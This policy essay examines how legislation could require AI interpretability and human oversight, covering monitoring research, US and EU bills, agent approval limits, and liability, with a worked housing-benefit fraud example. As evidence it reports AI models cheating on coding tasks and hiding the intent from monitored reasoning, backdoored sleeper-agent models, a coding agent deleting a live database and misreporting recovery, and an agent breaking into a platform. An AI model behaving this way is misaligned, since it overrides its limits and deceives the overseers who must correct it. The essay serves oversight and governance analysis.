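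Legislators can attach duties to each sensitive use, as the AI Act does with its high-risk list, or to the developer, regardless of how customers use the model. Regulating by use takes account of the context but may give the deployer a duty it can't fulfil. A bank that screens loan applicants with another company's language model usually can't examine the model's inner workings, because the developer keeps them secret. The developer can examine them but knows nothing about the applicants. Proposals on interpretability therefore mostly concern developers, and what these proposals can reasonably require depends on what developers can find out about their models.

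### What researchers can find inside a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that match something a person would recognise. In 2024, Anthropic extracted about 34 million such patterns, called features, from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers strengthened it, the model began mentioning the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This second step matters because a feature can be active without contributing to the answer.

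*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence of how the model reached one answer, but the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of the calculation.

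A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to recognise one thing in a model's activations, such as a harmful request. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that ordinary probes outperformed probes built on features, and it gave feature research a lower priority. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite similar evidence that rewording the prompt or training the model further often changes its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods do. They want the field to judge its findings by whether someone can use them to make a better decision and has tested that they help. Legislators could reasonably use the same criterion.

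In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that resembled a regulator's task. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. An outside auditor would still need much more access than a customer gets. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require such access, which outsiders rarely have for the most powerful models.

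### Whether anyone can show that a danger is absent

A rule on release would need a negative finding, for example that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers. Ordinary testing can't establish this. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no deception, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that shows no deception in 10,000 tests could still deceive people in 0.03 per cent of its answers. If it answered 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 deceptive answers a day. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising that a situation was a test, and some of these changes made the model misbehave more often.

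Examining a model's internals could in principle reveal what tests miss. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but simple probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and cautioned that deception arising naturally might look different inside the model.

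Showing that a mechanism is absent also requires a nearly complete search. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that his company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small one might contain a billion. If so, the researchers had seen about 3 per cent, and failing to find a deception feature there would be weak evidence that the model has none. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability won't reliably detect deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. In *Interpretability*, the UK's AI Security Institute still treats as open whether researchers can tell when a model is lying, and how they could argue that a method developed on today's models will work on later ones.

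Orgad and colleagues reply that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability, since external testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. They are probably right, but that doesn't mean interpretability can rule one out now. At present, a developer could show which mechanisms it searched for and how often its method finds deliberately planted ones, but it could not honestly certify that a model contains nothing dangerous.

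### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This "chain of thought" is much easier to read than activations, and it resembles the explanation that the law on loans or dismissals requires. But developers mostly train models to reach good answers, and the written steps can leave out how a model reached its answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models disclose what influences their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can also misrepresent how it reached an answer. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had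 added 36 and 59, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Its activations showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit.

Written reasoning can nevertheless reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that one of its models, while cheating on programming tasks, often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions and results. OpenAI then trained the first model to avoid such thoughts. It kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A law that punished developers for alarming reasoning in their models could easily have the same effect.

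In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of tests. Monitoring a model's reasoning worked considerably better than monitoring only its actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI found most of the leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity because new training methods could remove it. They recommended that developers measure how well their models can be monitored and consider the result when deciding whether to release a model.

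The two companies' results are compatible. A model has difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without writing some of it down, so an overseer has a fair chance of seeing it. But a model can reject a job applicant because of her name in a single step, without writing anything about the name. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for catching an agent that is planning something harmful than for explaining a rejection to an applicant. US law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for refusing credit, and a lender that copied a model's account into a refusal letter could not be confident that it had done so. Companies also often show users only a summary of the reasoning, which gives a deployer even less to check.

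### Making interpretability a condition of release

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know so little about how such powerful systems work. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and set Anthropic a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He argued against a legal requirement at that stage because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do, although people sometimes cite the essay in favour of one. Instead, he wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, and supported export controls on chips to gain time for the research.

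The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses the same MRI comparison and makes the commercial argument that organisations will hesitate to use unreliable AI systems where the stakes are high. This is a reason for governments to fund interpretability research, and perhaps to prefer systems they can inspect when they buy AI for sensitive work. It is a weaker reason to keep less interpretable models off the market, since customers who need reliability can refuse to buy them.

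A draft project for the UK would go much further. It proposes an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate, without which no company could offer a model above a certain level of risk to British users. The draft is an unsigned outline for designing such a rule and has no official status. To get the certificate, a developer would have to:

- demonstrate causal control over the parts of the model behind dangerous capabilities, such as starting tasks on its own or modifying itself;
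- pass checks for deception and for deliberately poor performance in tests;
- show that the results hold under unfamiliar conditions;
- let examiners inspect the model's parameters in a secure facility.

Examiners would keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. If the evidence were incomplete or easy to game, they would refuse the certificate, and the developer would have to offer a weaker model or block British users. App stores, payment companies and, as a last resort, internet providers would enforce this. The outline includes sensible safeguards against cheating, but it doesn't specify how much causal control is enough. With current methods, an examiner who took the first item seriously might have to refuse every leading model.

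US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have also proposed a condition for market access. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Examiners already know how to do this kind of testing, but it can't show that a danger is absent.

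### Whether a deadline would bring the science forward

A law can hardly set a pass mark for something nobody can measure. A mark set too high works as a ban that legislators never openly debated, while with one set too low, developers will get certificates for explaining a few harmless features, and the public may trust a model more than it should. Developers could also end up training models so that the examiners' tools find no problems, much as OpenAI's model learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning.

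Supporters of a requirement with a fixed deadline can answer that companies spend too little on interpretability because they can sell models without it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut certain exhaust emissions by 90 per cent within about five years, though they did not yet have the technology to do so. The carmakers won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. A fixed deadline for interpretability could similarly draw money and researchers into the field.

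Inspectors could measure exhaust gas in 1970, but there is no agreed measure of how well people understand a language model. The AI Act is also a discouraging precedent, since legislators postponed its high-risk duties when the technical standards weren't ready. A deadline would be easier to defend if it first applied to measurement. Developers could be required to report, by a set date, how many planted faults their methods find, including faults planted by outsiders. Legislators could decide on a pass mark after seeing a few years of results.

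As with medical software, one may prefer proof that a model performs well to an understanding of how it works. Societies license doctors and pilots by examining them, without understanding their brains, and could license models for particular uses in the same way. The comparison is weaker for hidden objectives, because examiners have much more experience with how people fail than with how models do. A fault in a model can also affect all its users at once, while a bad doctor harms only her own patients.

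### What legislatures have asked for instead

Legislatures have mostly asked developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models to publish information and report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four common elements (a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation), which do not include interpretability.

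| Law or bill | Main duties | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Mandatory audit | Approved in 2026 |
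| H.R. 8094 | Public information on training, uses, risks and tests | None required | In a House committee since March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | In House committees since July 2026 |

H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for large general-purpose models. The law firm Alston & Bird lists what companies would have to publish, including the sources of training data, known limitations, test results and safeguards in areas such as health care and finance. The list doesn't include how a model reaches an output. Don Beyer, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, has said that companies shouldn't have to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math" (Bloomberg Government, *AI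 Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Beyer also hopes the bill will help prevent wrongful loan refusals. The bill might help a bank choose a suitable model, but a refused applicant would learn nothing from the disclosures about her own case.

The FRONTIER Act is more demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed it from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under that draft, a federal centre would write voluntary guidelines on topics including interpretability, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The official summary of the bill the two representatives introduced in July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), doesn't mention interpretability.

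The July bill's duties would apply to developers of models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and would increase with a company's revenue and spending on AI. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to give a licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

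Interpretability could still become part of this system through the verifiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to have their methods approved, and they would lose their licences if technological progress made those methods obsolete. If researchers developed a dependable test for hidden objectives, the government could expect verifiers to use it without Congress passing a new law. This seems better than writing a method into the statute while the science is immature, although it relies on officials who follow the research closely.

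The bill would also require developers to report any model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company with good tools for detecting deception would have more to report than one that never looked. Unless verifiers check how hard each developer looked, the requirement could discourage the research on detecting deception that it depends on.

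Human oversight appears mainly in the definition of catastrophic risk. One part of the definition covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", commits a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer might argue that an attack falls outside this part because an employee had approved the agent's steps. Whether that argument succeeded would depend largely on how "meaningful" was interpreted, as with automated decisions under UK law. However, another part of the definition covers models that evade control.

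The government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. The UK outline would put the burden of proof on the developer. When nobody can prove much about a model's internals, who bears that burden largely decides whether the model stays on the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

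The bill has not moved since it was referred to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the new version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July version would have blocked new state duties on the same subjects. By late November, Trahan had released a summary but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the two House bills before early January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

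### Why people can't approve every action of an agent

These laws and bills contain little about supervising an agent while it works. Making the agent ask before each action, the obvious safeguard, quickly takes too much time. If an employee supervises five agents that each take one action a minute, she gets 300 requests an hour. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take her 100 minutes. She can either slow the agents down until they are barely useful or approve requests without reading them.

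The person approving an agent's actions sees them one at a time. Opening a customer file, compressing it and uploading it to a server can each look routine but may together be a data leak. Unlike a loan officer, she may not know what a given step is meant to achieve. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) that people might approve actions without enough time or context to judge them.

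Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which isn't necessarily careless. The company concluded that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures support it.

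### Approving less and limiting more

One alternative is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending a message or paying a stranger. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the employee with 300 requests an hour would have two or three left, and could spend several minutes on each. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails.

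Someone other than the agent should decide which actions are irreversible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Small actions can also add up, so a rule that requires approval for payments over €1,000 also needs a limit on the daily total. Otherwise, an agent could make fifty payments of €900 without approval.

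Limits on an agent's scope don't depend on anyone's attention. A deployer can restrict an agent to certain folders, websites and tools, give it a spending limit and end its access after an hour. If ordinary software enforces these limits from outside the model, they hold even when nobody understands why the agent tried to cross them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent in this way cut requests for permission by 84 per cent in internal use. An agent can still do harm within its limits, and one with very little access is of little use. The limits also need to fit the task, so the deployer has to set them, but the developer can supply the controls and strict default settings.

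Logs let people review an agent's actions afterwards. They should record what the agent did, with what permission and on whose instructions, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. The agent's own summary isn't a substitute, as the Replit case shows. Nobody can read thousands of entries a day, so a reviewer will need software to pick out unusual ones and should also check a random sample. Logs can't restore a deleted file, but they let a customer who was harmed show what happened, and they help the deployer set better limits.

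A person must also be able to stop an agent. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring the ability to shut models down fully, but the governor vetoed it, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer state bills. A federal bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would revive the idea by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

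## Ways to write a requirement that depends on context

An employee who gets 300 approval requests an hour from AI agents can't review them properly, even if she is competent and has the authority to reject them. A law that requires oversight suited to the context therefore has to account for changes in workload as well as differences between fields. Legislators have tried several ways of writing such a law, and scholars have proposed others.

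### A city's fraud checks at two workloads

Suppose a city uses a model to score housing benefit claims for the risk of fraud. Four reviewers divide the flagged claims among themselves, and can either stop each payment or let it continue. Each reviewer has about 10,000 working minutes a month. If the model flags 1,000 claims a month, they have about 40 minutes for each, enough to compare the claim with income records and phone the claimant. If the city then lowers the score at which the model flags a claim, and the number of flags rises to 10,000 a month, they have about 4 minutes for each, enough to read a summary.

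Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 flagged claims contain an error, but only 450 of the 9,000 added claims do, because the added claims looked less suspicious. The number of correct claims under review rises from 700 to 9,250. If reviewers wrongly stop 1 per cent of correct claims when they have 40 minutes per claim and 5 per cent when they have 4 minutes, the number of households that wrongly lose their benefit rises from 7 a month to about 460. At both workloads, a trained official with the power to overrule the model decides every flagged claim.

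### The forms in use

| Form | Example | Who judges the context, and when | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Canada's impact levels for federal systems | The department, before launch | Rate the likely harm as low |
| List of factors | The risks, autonomy and context of use in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | The provider, during design | Give most weight to the most convenient factor |
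| Functional test | The US test of whether a clinician can review the basis of software's advice | The developer, before sale | Supply the evidence to people who have no time to read it |
| Feasibility limit | South Korea's duty to explain results as far as technically feasible | The operator, when it plans its explanations | Choose a model that is hard to explain |

Under graded levels, the city would probably have the same duties at both workloads. If its level requires a person to make the final decision, the city meets that requirement even when the reviewer has only four minutes.

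A list of factors that includes "context of use" could cover the reviewers' workload, since the phrase is broad. But the provider weighs the factors before it knows how many reviewers the city will employ or where it will set the threshold. An authority could raise the problem later if it thought to ask for staffing figures.

A functional test can apply to the product or to each decision. The US test for medical software applies to the product, so software that displays all the evidence could pass however heavy its users' workload. California's duty to corroborate a dismissal applies to each decision. Under a similar duty, reviewers with four minutes would often find nothing to support a flag and would have to let the payment continue. The city could get around the duty by counting the data behind the score as corroboration.

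A feasibility limit can weaken the duty when it matters most. South Korea's limit covers only the explanation, which software can generate as easily for 10,000 claims as for 1,000. If a legislature applied a similar limit to human review, the city could argue that nobody can carefully review 10,000 claims, even though it chose that number. A regulator would find this hard to dispute because the city knows much more about its own costs than the regulator does.

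Whichever form the requirement takes, someone has to check what happens in practice. A commentary on Mondaq distinguishes between a stated control, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. The city's policy that an official reviews every flag is a stated control, and it is accurate at both workloads. The mechanism includes the reviewers' time, information and freedom to disagree. Evidence would include what they consulted and how often they overruled the model, since a record that someone clicked "approve" wouldn't be enough on its own.

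### A ban on unnecessary black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers a rule that would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed as well. Legislators would presumably choose the decisions in advance, and developers would compare models before using one.

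Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Using so many facts also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

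COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks, from its documentation, that people could interpret it if the owner published it. Her rule therefore has to cover secret models as well as complicated ones. Covering secret models would cost companies licence fees, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

Deciding who has to prove what would be difficult. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates the rule so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model with similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. A strict version would come close to a total ban, because nobody can search every possible model. A developer could easily evade a lenient version by building one crude points table and showing that it does worse than the black box. The developer could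 also choose the measure of performance that favours its own product.

Rudin's weaker alternative would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. Others could then judge whether the black box's extra accuracy is worthwhile. A company would still have little reason to try hard to build an accurate interpretable model, but it would risk embarrassment if a critic with access to the data built a better one. Rudin warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

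Either version might lead the city to use a points table that reviewers can read quickly, which would be useful if they have only four minutes. But both versions govern the choice of model, so the city could comply and still send its reviewers ten times as many claims.

### When someone should get an explanation

Explanations take time and money, so people don't expect one for every decision. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, describe when people do expect one from a human decision-maker. They find three conditions:

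1. Someone acted on the decision, and this affected another person.
2. It would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, usually because someone could then compensate the person or decide better in future.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used forbidden information or lacked necessary information, the result may make no sense, or the decision-maker may have had something to gain from deciding badly.

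Each condition is a matter of degree, and none settles the question alone. Weak grounds for suspicion may be enough to demand an explanation after a serious injury that a court can compensate, and strong grounds can justify demanding one even for a small harm. The group recommended that, for now, AI systems should have to meet roughly the same standard as humans.

Someone usually has to judge these conditions after the decision, and in a dispute that may be a court. But developers have to prepare to explain a decision before it is made. A doctor can often reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis when a patient sues, but nobody can reconstruct an output if the system has deleted its inputs. A law based on these conditions would therefore need a general duty to keep records, even if few people ever received an explanation.

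The third condition can be circular. A claimant may have no reason to suspect a mistake until she learns which fact counted against her, so an agency could avoid explaining anything by telling people very little. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a partial solution in US discrimination law, where statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group can sometimes oblige the decision-maker to explain. For benefits, it would be simpler to treat every stopped payment as sufficient grounds for requiring an explanation.

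Under these conditions, a claimant has little case for an explanation if the city flags her but pays her on time, and a strong one if she loses her benefit. A review of only four minutes is a reason to suspect an error, so the case for an explanation becomes stronger as the reviewers' workload rises, provided that claimants can find out about the workload. An explanation could help a claimant appeal, but it would not give the reviewers more time.

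### Assigning a type of oversight to each class of use

Some schemes specify a type of oversight for each class of use. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose three types in *AI and Human Oversight*. A "human in command" keeps ultimate authority over a system and its objectives, for example in public policy or defence. A "human in the loop" takes part in the decisions, which suits medium- and high-risk uses such as advice to clinicians. A "human on the loop" only monitors the system, which suits low-risk uses.

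An organisation would first identify the use, then assess its risk and choose the matching type of oversight. This is easy to follow, but the city could justify any of the three types. Kandikatla and Radeljić give financial fraud detection as an example for a human on the loop, so a city that wants to spend less on oversight could describe its model as fraud detection. But benefits are also a matter of public policy, which suggests a human in command, and a mistake can cost a family its rent money, which suggests a human in the loop.

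If the city chooses a human in the loop, the reviewer could have 40 minutes for each claim or only 4, and both would fit that description. Kandikatla and Radeljić also recommend technical, procedural and organisational controls, which could include a limit on reviewers' workload. Such a limit would probably matter more to the claimants than the "human in the loop" label.

### Proof before use

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sets out what an agency should have to prove before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

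The agency would first write a report to justify using the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and its code and training data are open to scrutiny. The tests should be stricter when more is at stake.

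| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

The city's choice of which claims to check is almost purely a prediction task, so a well-tested model could perhaps make it alone. The city also decides whether a claimant hid income or misunderstood the form, which requires discretion.

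If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests quick tests with members of the public, followed by tests with practitioners. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring its overseers afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green bases the proposal partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

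Before an agency can run such an experiment, it has to decide what its overseers should achieve, and many policies leave that unclear. Green gives the example of a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on risk scores in sentencing. By his account, the court wanted judges to use the scores without letting them change any decisions, which would also prevent the scores from improving decisions.

Green's proposal would produce direct evidence about the city's reviewers. If the city tested them with four minutes per file, it would probably find that they did badly. But it could test them with 40 minutes per file, get approval, and lower the threshold a month later, which would flag more files and leave less time for each. The council could prevent this by approving the system only for the number of flags per reviewer that the city had tested. A council might also approve a bad system because fraud checks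 are popular with voters, and that is harder to prevent.

### When precision is worth its cost

A limit on flags per reviewer is a precise rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to interpret them when making plans and courts have to interpret them again in each dispute. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn what it requires.

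Precision is therefore more likely to be worth its cost when the same situation arises often. Suppose a regulator has to spend €500,000 on experiments to find out how long a careful review of a benefit claim takes. Under a standard, each city would spend €20,000 on its own tests and legal advice. Under a rule, it would spend €2,000 on checking that it complies. The number of cities at which the rule pays for itself is

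500,000 / (20,000 − 2,000) ≈ 28

If only three cities used such models, a standard would be cheaper. It may also be cheaper when the technology changes quickly, because a regulator that wrote a rule instead would have to keep repeating its experiments.

This calculation leaves out the harm from a rule that fits badly. Thirty minutes may be too long for a claim with one missing payslip and too short for a self-employed claimant with five bank accounts. The regulator could instead require 15 minutes plus 10 for each source of income, which would fit better but be harder to write and check. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when someone supplies the detail as separate questions. A legislature can therefore begin with a standard and let a regulator add detailed rules once the regulator has seen enough cases. UK law allows something similar for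 "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions.

With a simple minimum of 30 minutes per flag, the city's four reviewers could handle at most 40,000 minutes / 30 = 1,333 flags a month. For 10,000 flags, the city would need 30 reviewers. An inspector could check the staffing from the number of flags and the staff records. But reviewers could leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, so the inspector would occasionally have to test them with files containing deliberate errors.

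### Who pays when the overseer is wrong

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. A claimant would therefore normally seek compensation from the city, and the reviewer would rarely have to pay. But the reviewer could lose her job, and the city could use her signature to argue that she, not the system, was at fault.

Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies that produced the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the operators could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the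 system.

Researchers call an overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The overseer's error can be hard to separate from a fault in the design. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A different design might have prevented some of these errors, so it would be unfair to blame the clinicians for all of them.

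Green would hold overseers less accountable if the agency should not have used the system, or if nobody could reasonably expect them to oversee it. By that test, a reviewer who has 40 minutes and never opens the file is at fault, but if she has only 4 minutes, most of the blame belongs to whoever lowered the threshold. Managers also influence mistakes if they discipline reviewers for missing fraud but never for wrongly stopping a payment, because reviewers will then tend to stop payments when in doubt.

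The law could instead make the city pay for every wrongly stopped benefit, regardless of whose fault it was. US product liability law works similarly, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a poor design, no matter how it arrived at that design, because it is better able to test the product than its customers.

Suppose the city owes €2,000 for each wrongful stop. It would pay €14,000 a month at the lower workload and about €920,000 at the higher one. Hiring 26 more reviewers at €5,000 a month each would cost €130,000 a month and allow 30 minutes per file. If this reduced wrongful stops to 1 per cent of correct claims, compensation would fall to about €185,000. The city would save roughly €600,000 a month by hiring them, even though no law specified how long a review should take.

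This incentive depends on people claiming. If only one wronged household in ten claimed, the city would pay about €92,000 if it kept its original four reviewers, which is less than the extra staff would cost. Paying each successful claimant ten times as much would restore the incentive, but courts are often reluctant to enforce payments far above the actual loss.

Bauer models a related problem in contracts where a provider promises to pay if its human oversight fails. If the client can prove the failure in only a share θ of cases, the payment must be at least 1/θ times the loss to compensate the client on average, or twice the loss when θ is 0.5. Failures are harder to prove if the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model, because the tool may make the same mistakes. If this lowers θ to 0.4, the payment must be at least 2.5 times the loss.

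English courts can enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract that exceeds the loss, if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that working human oversight could be such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only if promises to pay large sums already distinguished good providers from bad ones. Those promises are credible only if people expect courts to enforce them, so low penalties could persist. If insurers stopped covering such promises for long enough, providers might not resume making them even after the insurance returned.

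The 1/θ calculation is sound and useful beyond contracts, and the vicious circle is plausible. The model's predictions are much less certain. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the legal parameters rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model also concerns what providers owe their clients, so it doesn't settle what an overseer should owe or help a benefit claimant who has no contract with the provider.

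EU liability law also offers that claimant little. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that complex software was defective. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a family's loss of housing benefit. The family would have to rely on an appeal against the city's decision and on national rules about when public bodies must pay compensation.
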